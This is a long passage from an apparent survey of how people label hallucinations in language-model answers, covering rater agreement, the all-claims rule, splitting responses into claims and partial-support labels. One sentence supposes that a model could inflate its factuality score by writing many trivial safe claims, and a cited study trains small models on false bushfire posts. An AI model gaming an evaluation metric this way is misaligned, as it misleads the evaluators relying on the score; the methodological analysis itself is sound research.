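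In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a dataset of Arabic questions and answers, experts and reviewers agreed on whether a response contained an error with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa was 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the narrow type. The reviewers were checking labels that the experts had already assigned, which probably raised all three figures, and the dataset did not consist of long mixed responses.

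### The all-claims rule and long responses

A whole-response verdict usually rests on the all-claims rule, which is harder to satisfy in longer responses. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being correct, a response with 30 claims has a 74% chance of containing no errors, and one with 100 claims has a 37% chance. This is why GPT-5.5 improved much more per claim than per response. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's test used conversations in which earlier models had made mistakes, which should have given the newer model a small advantage.

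Raters' mistakes add up in the same way. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, independently, the chance of wrongly failing a sound response with n claims is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table shows this chance and how often two such raters would agree on the verdict if their mistakes were also independent of each other.

| Claims in a sound response | Chance that one rater fails it | Chance that two raters give the same verdict |
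|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 96% |
| 5 | 10% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 30 | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 77% |

Thirty claims is a realistic length, since the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues split into facts averaged 34.7 facts each. The two raters agree on 96% of individual claims at every length, but their verdicts on a sound 30-claim response match only about half the time. Agreement is higher at 100 claims only because both raters fail nearly every sound response of that length.

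Giving one verdict per response instead of one per claim lowers Cohen's kappa less than it lowers raw agreement. Suppose a batch consists of 30-claim responses, half with no fabrications and half with one. Two raters work independently, and each catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of sound claims. They would agree on 96% of claims and 70% of responses, but kappa would be 0.38 for claims and 0.29 for responses. Only one claim in sixty is fabricated, and this low prevalence already lowers kappa at the claim level.

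These calculations assume that a rater's mistakes are independent from claim to claim. But a rater who misreads a paragraph of the source may wrongly flag every claim based on it. If mistakes always came in groups of three, 30 claims would be equivalent to ten independent ones, and the rater would fail 18% of sound responses instead of 45%. If the rater flagged either every claim in a response or none, they would fail 2% of sound responses.

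The agreement figures also hold only if the two raters make their mistakes independently. If both lack the same background knowledge, they will flag the same sound claims and agree more often. Two raters who made identical mistakes would agree on every verdict but still fail 45% of sound 30-claim responses.

### Whether raters apply the rule

A rater can also ignore the all-claims rule and pass a response that is mostly sound. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected this was common in datasets of human-labelled summaries. They thought raters might rely on an overall impression because checking every sentence against a source is demanding.

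To test this, they compared two ways of combining sentence labels, where 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. *Minimum aggregation* takes the lowest label, so one unsupported sentence fails the summary, as the all-claims rule requires. *Mean aggregation* takes the average, so a summary with two supported sentences out of three gets 0.67. A rater who averages might pass anything that is at least half supported. That rater would fail the Tolvik answer when counting sentences (1 of 3 supported) but pass it when counting claims (3 of 5).

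Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks that label each summary only as a whole. They had five open-weight LLM judges label each sentence, then measured how well the minimum and the mean of those sentence labels correlated with the summary's label. If raters follow the all-claims rule and a judge makes no mistakes, the minimum equals the raters' label, so its correlation is 1. The mean correlates less closely because it varies among failed summaries, which are all labelled 0. For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an independent 80% chance of being supported, the mean's correlation would be 0.89. Zhang and colleagues therefore take it as a sign that raters are averaging when the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum.

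A judge's mistakes can produce the same pattern. One wrongly flagged sentence in a sound ten-sentence summary lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but the mean only to 0.9. The test is therefore valid only if the judge's error rate per sentence is below a threshold, which depends on summary length and the share of supported sentences. Zhang and colleagues calculated thresholds of 17.5% for the benchmark AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For DiverSumm and HaluEval, they found that any error rate below 50% was low enough.

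To estimate the actual error rates, the researchers labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark themselves. Every judge's estimated rate was below the threshold, ranging from 10.0% for Qwen3-32B on HaluEval to 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on AggreFact-Other. The 95% confidence intervals they list extend above the thresholds for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other, although they write that the intervals were below the thresholds. The calculation also assumes that judges wrongly reject supported sentences as often as they wrongly accept unsupported ones. That may not hold, because the prompt told judges to reject a sentence when in doubt.

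The table shows each judge's two correlations, with the minimum first and the mean second.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
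| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean does better than the minimum for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. For Qwen3-8B on AggreFact-CNN, the minimum is better by 0.002. But the results on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval both have problems.

HaluEval's differences are the most precise because its 20,000 summaries leave each correlation uncertain by only about 0.01. But no human rater judged these summaries. Li and colleagues treated existing summaries of news articles as faithful and had ChatGPT write a hallucinated counterpart for each. The mean could be ahead only because some of the unchecked existing summaries contain unsupported sentences. The test did not include the 5,000 ChatGPT responses that people did label.

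AggreFact-Other includes many texts that are not summaries, and the program that split them into sentences often produced fragments. The researchers could label only 28 of the 61 sentences in their sample. By those labels, only 4% of the texts mixed supported and unsupported sentences, partly because so few sentences per text were left. When every sentence in a text has the same label, the minimum and the mean are identical, so judges' mistakes may account for much of the difference between the two.

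Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum, which passes a text if at least one sentence passes. On AggreFact-Other, it correlated with the labels better than the minimum did for all five judges, and better than the mean did for two. The judges were probably flagging too many sentences, since raters are unlikely to pass a text because of one good sentence.

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty of 0.06 to 0.10 in each correlation. These small differences don't rule out averaging by the raters, because the test has little power to detect it on these benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues simulated a perfect judge and found that if 60% of the labels came from averaging, the mean's correlation would be only 0.03 higher on AggreFact-CNN. On DiverSumm, the two correlations would be equal if 40% of the labels came from averaging.

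For 300 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, raters also marked individual errors instead of judging the summary as a whole. Any summary with a mark later received a failing label. This conversion applies the all-claims rule automatically, so a summary with an error could pass only if the rater missed the error or accepted the passage.

Raters who follow the rule but overlook errors can appear to be averaging. A rater who misses 30% of unsupported sentences will pass 30% of summaries that contain one, 9% of those that contain two and about 3% of those that contain three. The pass rate falls as errors accumulate, much as it would if the rater were averaging. The correlations can't separate the two explanations, which call for different remedies. Clearer instructions might help a rater who averages, while one who overlooks errors needs more time or less text to check.

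### Errors in summaries that had passed

Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors directly. They took summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, and checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Share of faithful-labelled summaries flagged by all five judges | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
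| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

The review confirmed errors in 61 of the 78 flagged sentences, which is good evidence that some "faithful" labels are wrong. In one summary, for example, Barcelona were six points clear at the top of the league, but in the source the manager was six games away from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were text left over from web pages, such as a prompt to click for the latest Manchester United news. A rater who labelled that summary faithful may have thought the leftover text irrelevant to its accuracy.

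The review is weaker evidence about how common these errors are, or why raters let them through. The researchers did the checking themselves, and although they hid the models' labels, they labelled only the flagged sentences, so they could tell which ones the judges had rejected. Only 15 faithful-labelled summaries in AggreFact-CNN had been flagged by all five judges. The high rate on HaluEval again concerns summaries that no rater had passed.

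Another test avoided some of these problems by using human labels for individual sentences. A language model split about 10,000 sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into smaller claims, and the same five judges labelled each claim. For every judge on both datasets, the mean of a sentence's claim labels correlated better with the human label than the minimum did, by 0.105 to 0.160 on TofuEval and by 0.029 to 0.099 on MSumBench.

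From each dataset, Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten sentences that people had passed but in which all five judges had flagged a claim. They confirmed an error in four of the TofuEval sentences and five of the MSumBench ones. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386, while the source referred to Resolution 21-0386. Because fewer than half of the flags were confirmed, the judges' mistakes could explain much of the difference in correlations here too. But the confirmed errors show that even a verdict on a single sentence can hide a wrong detail.

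Whether raters average or overlook errors, their labels affect how researchers rank automatic judges. Zhang and colleagues point out that a judge that averages can agree with such labels more often than one that applies the all-claims rule correctly. A high agreement score therefore doesn't show that a judge is strict. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models trained on these labels may learn that long, mostly correct responses are acceptable.

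### One rater and the average of three

*Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, a small University of Ljubljana study by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, reports direct figures for human agreement on long responses. Three cognitive science students labelled 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The responses averaged 564 tokens. "Confabulation" here means unsupported, fabricated or misleading information presented as fact, and 359 responses (59%) counted as confabulatory. The prompts were designed to elicit confabulations, so this is not a rate for ordinary use.

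The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between responses, was 0.605 for one student rater and 0.821 for the average of three. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula for the average of k raters, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the figure for one rater. With three raters, this is 3 × 0.605 / (1 + 2 × 0.605), or 0.821. Averaging cancels out mistakes that raters don't share, so the average of ten raters who agreed no better than these would have a reliability of 0.94.

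The one-rater figure applies to a study that uses labels from a single person, because the figure for the average applies only if every response gets three ratings. With two-class labels and this many responses, the one-rater figure is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, so it can be compared, cautiously, with the 0.811 that Li and colleagues reported for their selected raters. If the 0.605 refers to the students' yes-or-no labels, two students would have agreed on roughly 81% of responses.

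That is well above the 50% calculated for two raters on a sound 30-claim response. This may be because most of the responses weren't sound, and a rater needs to find only one of several errors to fail a response. The verdict may also have often depended on one obvious feature. The students labelled eight types of confabulation, including "false presupposition", and a rater can fail a response for accepting a false premise without checking the other claims.

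### Failed responses that differ

The all-claims rule can also hide progress, because it gives the same label to a response with one invented date as to one that is invented throughout. If a developer cut the number of invented claims in every response from 15 to one, the share of failed responses would stay at 100%.

Agreement figures also don't show which claims the raters objected to. If one rater fails a biography over a date of birth and another fails it over a job title, they count as agreeing, even if each thinks the other's objection is mistaken. Li and colleagues' raters also listed the passages they objected to, so such cases can be identified, but the kappa of 0.811 covers only the yes-or-no verdicts.

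## Splitting a response into smaller units

Labelling a response one claim at a time shows which claims raters objected to. But someone first has to decide what the claims are, and two people can split the same paragraph differently. Min and colleagues' FActScore is an early version of this procedure, and researchers still use its grading method. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five newer models.

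### From a paragraph to a score

The first step is to split the text into smaller units. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split summaries at conjunctions and punctuation because they found that sentences held too much information for one label. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) kept whole sentences for medical answers because the answers were fairly short and smaller units would have cost too much. Bouchard and colleagues had a language model write out the claims, about 25 per response.

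Each piece then has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "It cost 2.4 million kroner" without knowing that "it" is the Tolvik Bridge. Rewriting the sentence solves this but can introduce mistakes. "It was probably a local firm" should become "A local firm probably built the Tolvik Bridge", and a rewrite that drops "probably" turns a guess into an unqualified claim that was not in the response. Krishna et al. and Bologna et al. avoided rewriting by highlighting each unit in the full text. One rater in Bologna et al.'s study still found this "kind of tricky" because they had to keep the surrounding text in mind.

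The next step is to remove units that nobody can check. "I could not find who built it" makes no claim about the bridge, and no source could settle an opinion such as "it is a handsome bridge". Bouchard and colleagues used a model to classify claims as objective or subjective and kept only the objective ones.

Raters or programs then look for evidence, which in the FActScore procedure comes from the Wikipedia article on the subject. Krishna and colleagues' raters had to search stories and research papers thousands of words long, so the researchers tested whether highlighting the likely passages would help. Half of the clauses in this test were sound, and the researchers had altered the other half to make them false. Raters judged 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them. Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.71 without highlights, 0.64 when a program chose the passages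 and 0.63 when the researchers chose them by hand. The program's highlights did cut the time spent on the first five clauses of a summary from 116 to 85 seconds per clause, but raters soon knew the source well enough not to need them.

A rater then labels each unit, usually as supported or unsupported, and the researcher combines the labels, most often by averaging them. Averaging gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong adjective. Bouchard and colleagues compared the average and the minimum of automatic confidence scores, and the minimum's correlation with the accuracy of whole responses was lower by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But they also measured accuracy by averaging over units, which gave the average an advantage.

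### How the split changes the score

The five plain claims in the Tolvik response came from separating the 1974 closure from the flood. Krishna and colleagues' rule would leave "It closed in 1974 after a flood" whole, because it has no conjunction or internal punctuation. A more thorough extractor might separate the fact that the bridge closed from the year it closed. The table leaves out the abstention and the hedged guess. Its last column assumes that two raters disagree only about whether the source supports the flood.

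| Split | Supported units | Score | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Claims, with the flood separate | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Claims, with the closure and its year also separate | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 83% |

The response and the raters' opinions are the same in every row. A long list of trivial true claims therefore raises both the score and the agreement, so a model could gain by writing sentences that split into many safe claims.

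The choice between sentences and claims matters much more. Bouchard and colleagues used a language model to grade the same model-written biographies sentence by sentence and claim by claim.

| Model | Claims graded correct | Sentences graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-4 | 68.6% | 41.1% |

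The sentence figures are 26 to 30 points lower than the claim figures. Most of this gap is expected, because a single incorrect claim makes the whole sentence fail. If each of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims had an independent 72.3% chance of being correct, 52% of sentences with two claims would be entirely correct, and 38% of sentences with three. The model's actual sentence figure is 46.2%, which is between the two. The researchers removed subjective material only from the claims, which may also explain part of the gap. The two Gemini models rank in the opposite order on the two measures, but they are only about a point apart on each.

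Smaller units also made errors easier to detect automatically. Bouchard and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a correct unit a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. The best scores were 0.80 for claims and 0.716 for sentences. But one family of detectors, which turns each unit into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently, usually did better with sentences. In the researchers' example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" A model can correctly answer "comedian" or "writer", and the detector will treat the different answers as a sign of error. The original sentence listed all five of her professions, so a question based on it had one complete answer.

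### Spread between raters on whole and split summaries

The finding that raters agree better on smaller units comes from Krishna and colleagues. They surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words and found only 44 in which people had evaluated summaries of that length. Raters judged each summary as a whole in 37 of these papers and judged smaller pieces in six. Only 12 of the 44 reported any measure of agreement.

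To compare the two methods, the researchers had 120 summaries rated both ways, with three raters for each method. Raters either scored the whole summary or marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the researchers averaged the clause labels. Some summaries described the plots of science fiction stories from the SQuALITY dataset, and others described biomedical papers from PubMed. For half of the model-written PubMed summaries, the researchers stopped the model from copying any six words in a row from the paper. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

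| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Averaged clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Averaged clause labels vary less from rater to rater in these figures, but averaging narrows the spread by itself, so the figures don't show that raters agree better about a clause than about a summary. If raters' labels for a single clause have a standard deviation of 0.30, and their disagreements are independent from clause to clause, the average over 20 clauses has a standard deviation of 0.30/√20, or 0.067. On a 100-point scale this is 6.7 points, very close to the PubMed and SQuALITY figures.

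A typical deviation of 0.30 per clause is realistic. Krishna and colleagues report in an appendix that all three raters gave a clause the same label 82% of the time for SQuALITY and 74% for PubMed, which implies typical deviations of 0.24 and 0.29. Twenty clauses is also a plausible length, since the researchers put a 24-word summary at two or three clauses and their own summaries averaged over 200 words. With these numbers, averaging alone would give a spread of about 5.5 points for SQuALITY and 6.6 for PubMed.

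Their experiment with fewer labels supports the same conclusion. When they used half of the clauses in each summary, the spread rose by 30% to 40%. Halving the number of independent units should raise it by a factor of √2, or 41%. On PubMed, whole-summary scores varied less than clause scores when raters labelled 30% of the clauses or fewer. The square-root rule predicts this too, because labelling 30% of the clauses should raise the spread of clause scores from 7.3 to 7.3 × √(1/0.3) = 13.3, which is more than the 11.8 for whole-summary scores.

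A small spread between raters doesn't show that a method is useful. Raters who tossed a coin for each of 20 clauses would have a standard deviation of 11.2 points, slightly less than that of the raters who read the PubMed summaries and scored them as a whole. The coin-tossers' scores wouldn't show which summary was better, so a spread has to be compared with the real differences between summaries. Krishna and colleagues measured how closely the ratings correlated with automatic scores and how much that correlation depended on which raters they happened to have. On PubMed, the average uncertainty in the correlation was 0.15 with clause labels and 0.35 with whole-summary scores. This is better support for clause labels than the spread is, because correlation doesn't depend on the width of a scale.

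Averaging helps less when a rater's mistakes come in groups. If the disagreements on any two clauses of a summary had a correlation of only 0.1, the spread for 20 clauses would be 0.114 instead of 0.067.

The scales also differed, with raters scoring whole SQuALITY summaries from 1 to 100 but using only five points for PubMed. If those five points are 25 apart on the 100-point scale, and two raters agree while the third is one step away, the standard deviation is 14.4, which makes a mild disagreement look large.

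Different people did the two kinds of rating, too. The whole-summary scores for SQuALITY came from an earlier study, whose raters had helped to create the dataset. For PubMed, the researchers hired three new people to give the whole-summary scores, two with doctorates in biomedical fields, so that having labelled the clauses wouldn't influence them. The clause raters had scored at least 85% on a qualifying test that used altered clauses. Some of the difference in spread could come from the raters or their training.

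Agreement on individual clauses is a more direct measure. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed, and Randolph's kappa was 0.76 and 0.65. The study has no kappa for whole summaries for comparison. The gap between the two coefficients for PubMed suggests that about three quarters of the clauses received the same label, presumably "supported". That imbalance would lower Fleiss' kappa but not affect Randolph's.

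Splitting the text doesn't make up for unsuitable raters either. Krishna and colleagues gave the qualifying task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and to freelancers with professional writing experience. Both groups judged clauses using the same two labels. The Mechanical Turk workers labelled 62% of clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15, while the freelancers labelled 90% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71.

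### Physicians rating whole answers and sentences

Bologna and colleagues' experiment avoids several of these problems because the same people rated the same answers both ways on the same scale. They took 100 questions from real patients and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B. Six physicians formed two groups of three, and each group rated 150 answers. They rated each whole answer and, separately, up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. In both cases, they judged whether the text was correct, whether it was relevant and whether it communicated risks.

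The physicians used a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to three points. The researchers also combined each physician's sentence ratings into a pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sampled sentence was incorrect. It passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on risk if at least one sentence mentioned a risk. The right-hand column therefore contains one agreement figure for individual sentences and one for whole answers judged from their sentences.

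| Question | Randolph's kappa, whole-answer rating | Randolph's kappa, the two sentence-based schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues conclude that smaller units suit factual questions, but that relevance should be judged on the whole answer. For example, one patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. A sentence on how the drug reduces skin oil doesn't answer either question, but it helps to explain why the drug isn't an antibiotic. One physician could call that sentence relevant and another could call it padding, even if both agreed that the whole answer was relevant. For risks, the problem is often that the answer left out a warning, so there is no sentence to label.

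The low relevance figure for the two-class verdict is harder to explain. Either of its two possible values implies that a pair of physicians agreed on only about 65% of answers. In the rest, one physician found at least one relevant sentence and the other found none, which is surprising for answers that mostly seemed relevant when read as a whole.

The correctness result also needs care, because the physicians rarely found errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's correctness score was 0.92 when they rated whole answers and 0.98 when they rated sentences. The score for physician-written answers rose from 0.78 to 0.99. If two physicians each called 97% of items correct at random, Randolph's kappa would still be 0.91 on a three-point scale and 0.88 with two classes. If they each called 88% correct at random, which is about the average score for whole answers, kappa would be 0.67 on the three-point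 scale.

Much of the rise from 0.74 to about 0.90 could therefore come from "incorrect" labels being rare at the sentence level. The kappa values can't show whether the physicians agreed on which sentences were wrong. Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa, saying it captures agreement between experts better than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, but either of those would have helped to show whether the physicians agreed on the errors.

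The higher scores for physicians' own answers may still reflect a benefit of rating one sentence at a time. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters who see a whole answer give credit for length and style when they should judge only correctness, and that rating each sentence separately discourages this.

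Six answers came up twice, so that the physicians' ratings could be compared with their own earlier ones. They repeated their correctness rating in 35 of 36 comparisons (97.2%) for whole answers and 86.4% of the time for sentences. Different physicians, by contrast, agreed more on sentences than on whole answers, but the sample of repeated answers is too small to show a reliable difference.

### Where a unit begins and ends

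Raters who mark passages themselves must split and label the text at the same time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, found many inconsistent boundaries in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which people had marked hallucinated passages in model answers. One marked passage included only the first two characters of the three-character word for "producer". Raters also differed over whether to include percentage signs and closing brackets.

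Liu and colleagues instead asked 40 people to correct 150 answers in a word processor that tracked changes, and treated every deleted token as hallucinated. Four people corrected each answer, two using Google and two using GPT-4o. The researchers measured raw agreement token by token, averaged over pairs of people.

Average agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for the original marking. Rewriters also found more, unanimously deleting an average of 157 tokens per answer, compared with the 30 that the original raters unanimously marked. With a 50% threshold instead of unanimity, the figures were 269 and 195. Liu and colleagues think that rewriting keeps people more focused because they have to end up with a correct text.

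The comparison has several weaknesses. The original raters were different people and could consult only Wikipedia. Up to six of them rated each answer, which makes unanimity harder to reach. If each rater independently catches 90% of wrong tokens, all members of a group of four will catch a given wrong token 66% of the time, compared with 53% for a group of six.

The agreement figures also don't correct for chance. The lower one, 0.462, is below the 50% or more that raters would reach by marking tokens at random, all at the same rate. This suggests that the original raters had very different habits, with some marking single words and others whole sentences, for example, or that something went wrong when Liu and colleagues reconstructed agreement from the published proportions.

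Participants who rewrite an answer may delete text that isn't fabricated. One of the answers stated that David Sandberg's first film as a director was *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, and added that the film had won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, but it no longer fit once the answer was about another film. Rewriting therefore measures how much text an error affects, which can be much more than the error itself.

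It also leaves some disagreements about boundaries unresolved. To correct the Tolvik response, one person might delete "It cost 2.4 million kroner", while another who had found the true price would change only the number. A rewriter's knowledge also affects how much they delete. Participants with a background in computer science deleted about 3,250 tokens each, and the others, mostly from the humanities, deleted about 4,070. Many of the questions were about history or art, which may explain the difference.

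### Naming the claim in advance

Researchers who already know which claim matters can ask about it directly instead of splitting the response. Tian and Rizoiu did this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a study of false information in training data. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of some kind, and police charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts falsely reported that police there had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained small models on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, and then asked them about the fires.

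Two raters independently labelled 240 of the resulting narratives without knowing how each model had been trained. They answered several questions about each narrative and could choose "uncertain".

| Question about the narrative | Narratives with the same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assert that there were arrests for arson? | 240 (100%) | 1.000 |
| Does it give a wrong number of people charged over deliberately lit fires? | 240 (100%) | 1.000 |
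| Does it give an unsupported figure for the share of fires with a particular cause? | 239 (99.6%) | 0.798 |
| Does it base a recommendation on an unsupported premise? | 234 (97.5%) | 0.675 |
| Does it overstate people's legal status? | 218 (90.8%) | 0.558 |
| Is it responsive to the prompt? | 126 (52.5%) | 0.122 |

The raters, the texts and the unit were the same throughout, so the differences come from the questions. "NSW police reported 13 people were arrested for arson" plainly asserts arrests, and the instructions settled the less obvious cases by excluding denials and quotations that the narrative didn't endorse. Responsiveness has no such phrase to look for. Agreement on it was so poor that Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that depended on it. (The third row is another case of a rare label. A single disagreement would lower kappa to 0.798 if one rater had flagged three narratives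 and the other had flagged two of those three.)

A whole-response label can therefore be perfectly reliable when it concerns one named claim. Bologna and colleagues' physicians agreed much more on the relevance of a whole answer than Tian and Rizoiu's raters did on responsiveness, perhaps because the physicians had a detailed codebook with examples. The two studies use different agreement coefficients, but Randolph's kappa for responsiveness would still be only about 0.29 with three labels.

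When researchers name a claim in advance, raters find only what the researchers thought of. One model trained on the false posts wrote that the number of fires had "increased to 1,366", with no mention of arrests. It received a "no" on the arrest question whether or not the figure had any basis. Most of the narratives were also probably easy to search, since the models could write no more than 160 tokens. For an answer like the one about the Tolvik Bridge, raters asked "Does it state a cost that the source doesn't contain?" would catch the invented price but miss the flood.

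### Time, cost and labelling only some of the units

In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took an average of 239.3 seconds to rate a whole answer and 459.8 seconds to rate its sampled sentences. They earned $25 an hour, so the ratings cost $1.66 and $3.19 per answer, respectively. The physicians found sentence ratings harder and more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and were about equally confident in both.

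Longer summaries take more time to rate because they contain more clauses. Krishna and colleagues' raters took a median of 41.4 seconds per clause without highlights, so a 20-clause summary would take about 14 minutes. Rewriting took Liu and colleagues' participants about four minutes per answer.

Labelling only a random selection of units can save time. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences correlated at more than 0.8 with ratings based on six. If the time fell in proportion, rating three sentences would take about 230 seconds, slightly less than rating the whole answer. The correlation is inflated, however, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of all six.

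Krishna and colleagues compared scores based on half of the clauses in each summary with scores based on all of them. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was between 0.78 and 0.89. They gave each rater a different random half, which worked better than giving every rater the same half. With three raters, this leaves only about one clause in eight unlabelled.

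Partial labelling saves less time when the source is long. A rater who labels half of the clauses still has to read the whole story or paper, which almost all of Krishna and colleagues' raters considered necessary. Raters took by far the longest on the first clauses of a summary, and partial labelling removes some of the later, faster ones.

Partial labelling also works better for estimating a model's average score than for checking whether a particular response contains a fabrication. To estimate the average, a researcher can label a few units in each of many responses, because overcounts and undercounts tend to average out. But if one of a response's six sentences is fabricated and a rater reads three at random, the rater will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial labels may not work well for summaries with very few errors, although the summaries they studied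 in 2023 had many.

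## Graded labels and partial support

Even after splitting a response into claims, raters may want a label between "supported" and "unsupported". They can mean three things by it. With *mixed support*, the source supports one part of the claim but not another. With *weak evidence*, the source makes the whole claim more likely without establishing it. With *rater doubt*, the source may be conclusive, but the rater isn't sure how to interpret it.

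A rater could call the Tolvik sentence "It closed in 1974 after a flood" partially supported for any of these reasons. The source confirms the closure and the year but doesn't mention a flood, so the support is mixed. Splitting the sentence removes this problem, because the 1974 closure is then supported, but the flood claim can still get a middle label. According to the source, the bridge closed for repairs, which one rater may treat as weak evidence of flood damage. Another may be unsure whether "after a flood" means that the flood caused the closure or only came before it.

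Raters may choose "partially supported" because the evidence is weak or because they are unsure how to judge it. They need a written rule on how much evidence is enough in the first case, and clearer instructions or a second opinion in the second. A researcher who sees only the label can't tell which would help. Two raters can also agree on the label for different reasons.

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that pairs claims from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite, used an early partial-support label. Its raters also judged smaller parts of each claim, which shows where support is mixed. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of model-written summaries, used two other in-between labels. "Questionable" is for passages that some people would call hallucinations and others wouldn't, so it is close to a label for rater doubt. "Benign" is for content that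 isn't in the source but that a reader would accept because common sense or general knowledge supports it. Like Ding and colleagues' "Out-Dependent", "Benign" describes a kind of addition and doesn't measure how much of the passage the source supports.

### What partially supported claims lack

*Verifiable by Construction*, a clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from that of *Averaging Bias*, gives detailed figures on what partial support consists of. The researchers asked 14 models to answer 222 synthetic questions about four medical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quote. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then read each sentence that had at least one accurate quote and classified the quotes as supporting the sentence fully, partially or not at all, or contradicting it.

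Across all 14 models, the judge labelled 7,049 sentences: 55.4% as fully supported, 42.9% as partially supported and 1.7% as unsupported or contradicted. For 2,607 of the 3,027 partially supported sentences (86%), the judge withheld full support because the quotes didn't cover a detail. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The quote gave the dose and its purpose but not when to start. This is mixed support, and splitting the sentence would isolate the unsupported detail.

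The other 14% overstated their quotes. Some turned "should" into "must", some extended advice about diabetic patients to all patients, and a few presented an association as a cause. Splitting helps less with these, because the quote is relevant to the claim but too weak to establish it.

Labelling sentences only as "fully supported" or "not fully supported" would also hide a difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4.1-mini. The quotes fully supported similar shares of their sentences, 37.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 36.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. But they gave no support for 12.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's sentences, compared with 0.3% of Claude Opus 5's. This difference matters because a clinician has less to look up when a quote is missing a date than when it is about something else.

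A partially supported sentence can still be correct. When a model's quotes didn't cover a detail in its sentence, Zhang and colleagues had the judge search for that detail in the guideline sections the model had read. The judge found a passage for 2,453 of these 2,607 sentences. A program confirmed that the passages existed, but nobody checked by hand that each one established the missing detail. The models therefore probably quoted too little in most of these cases and fabricated details in only a few.

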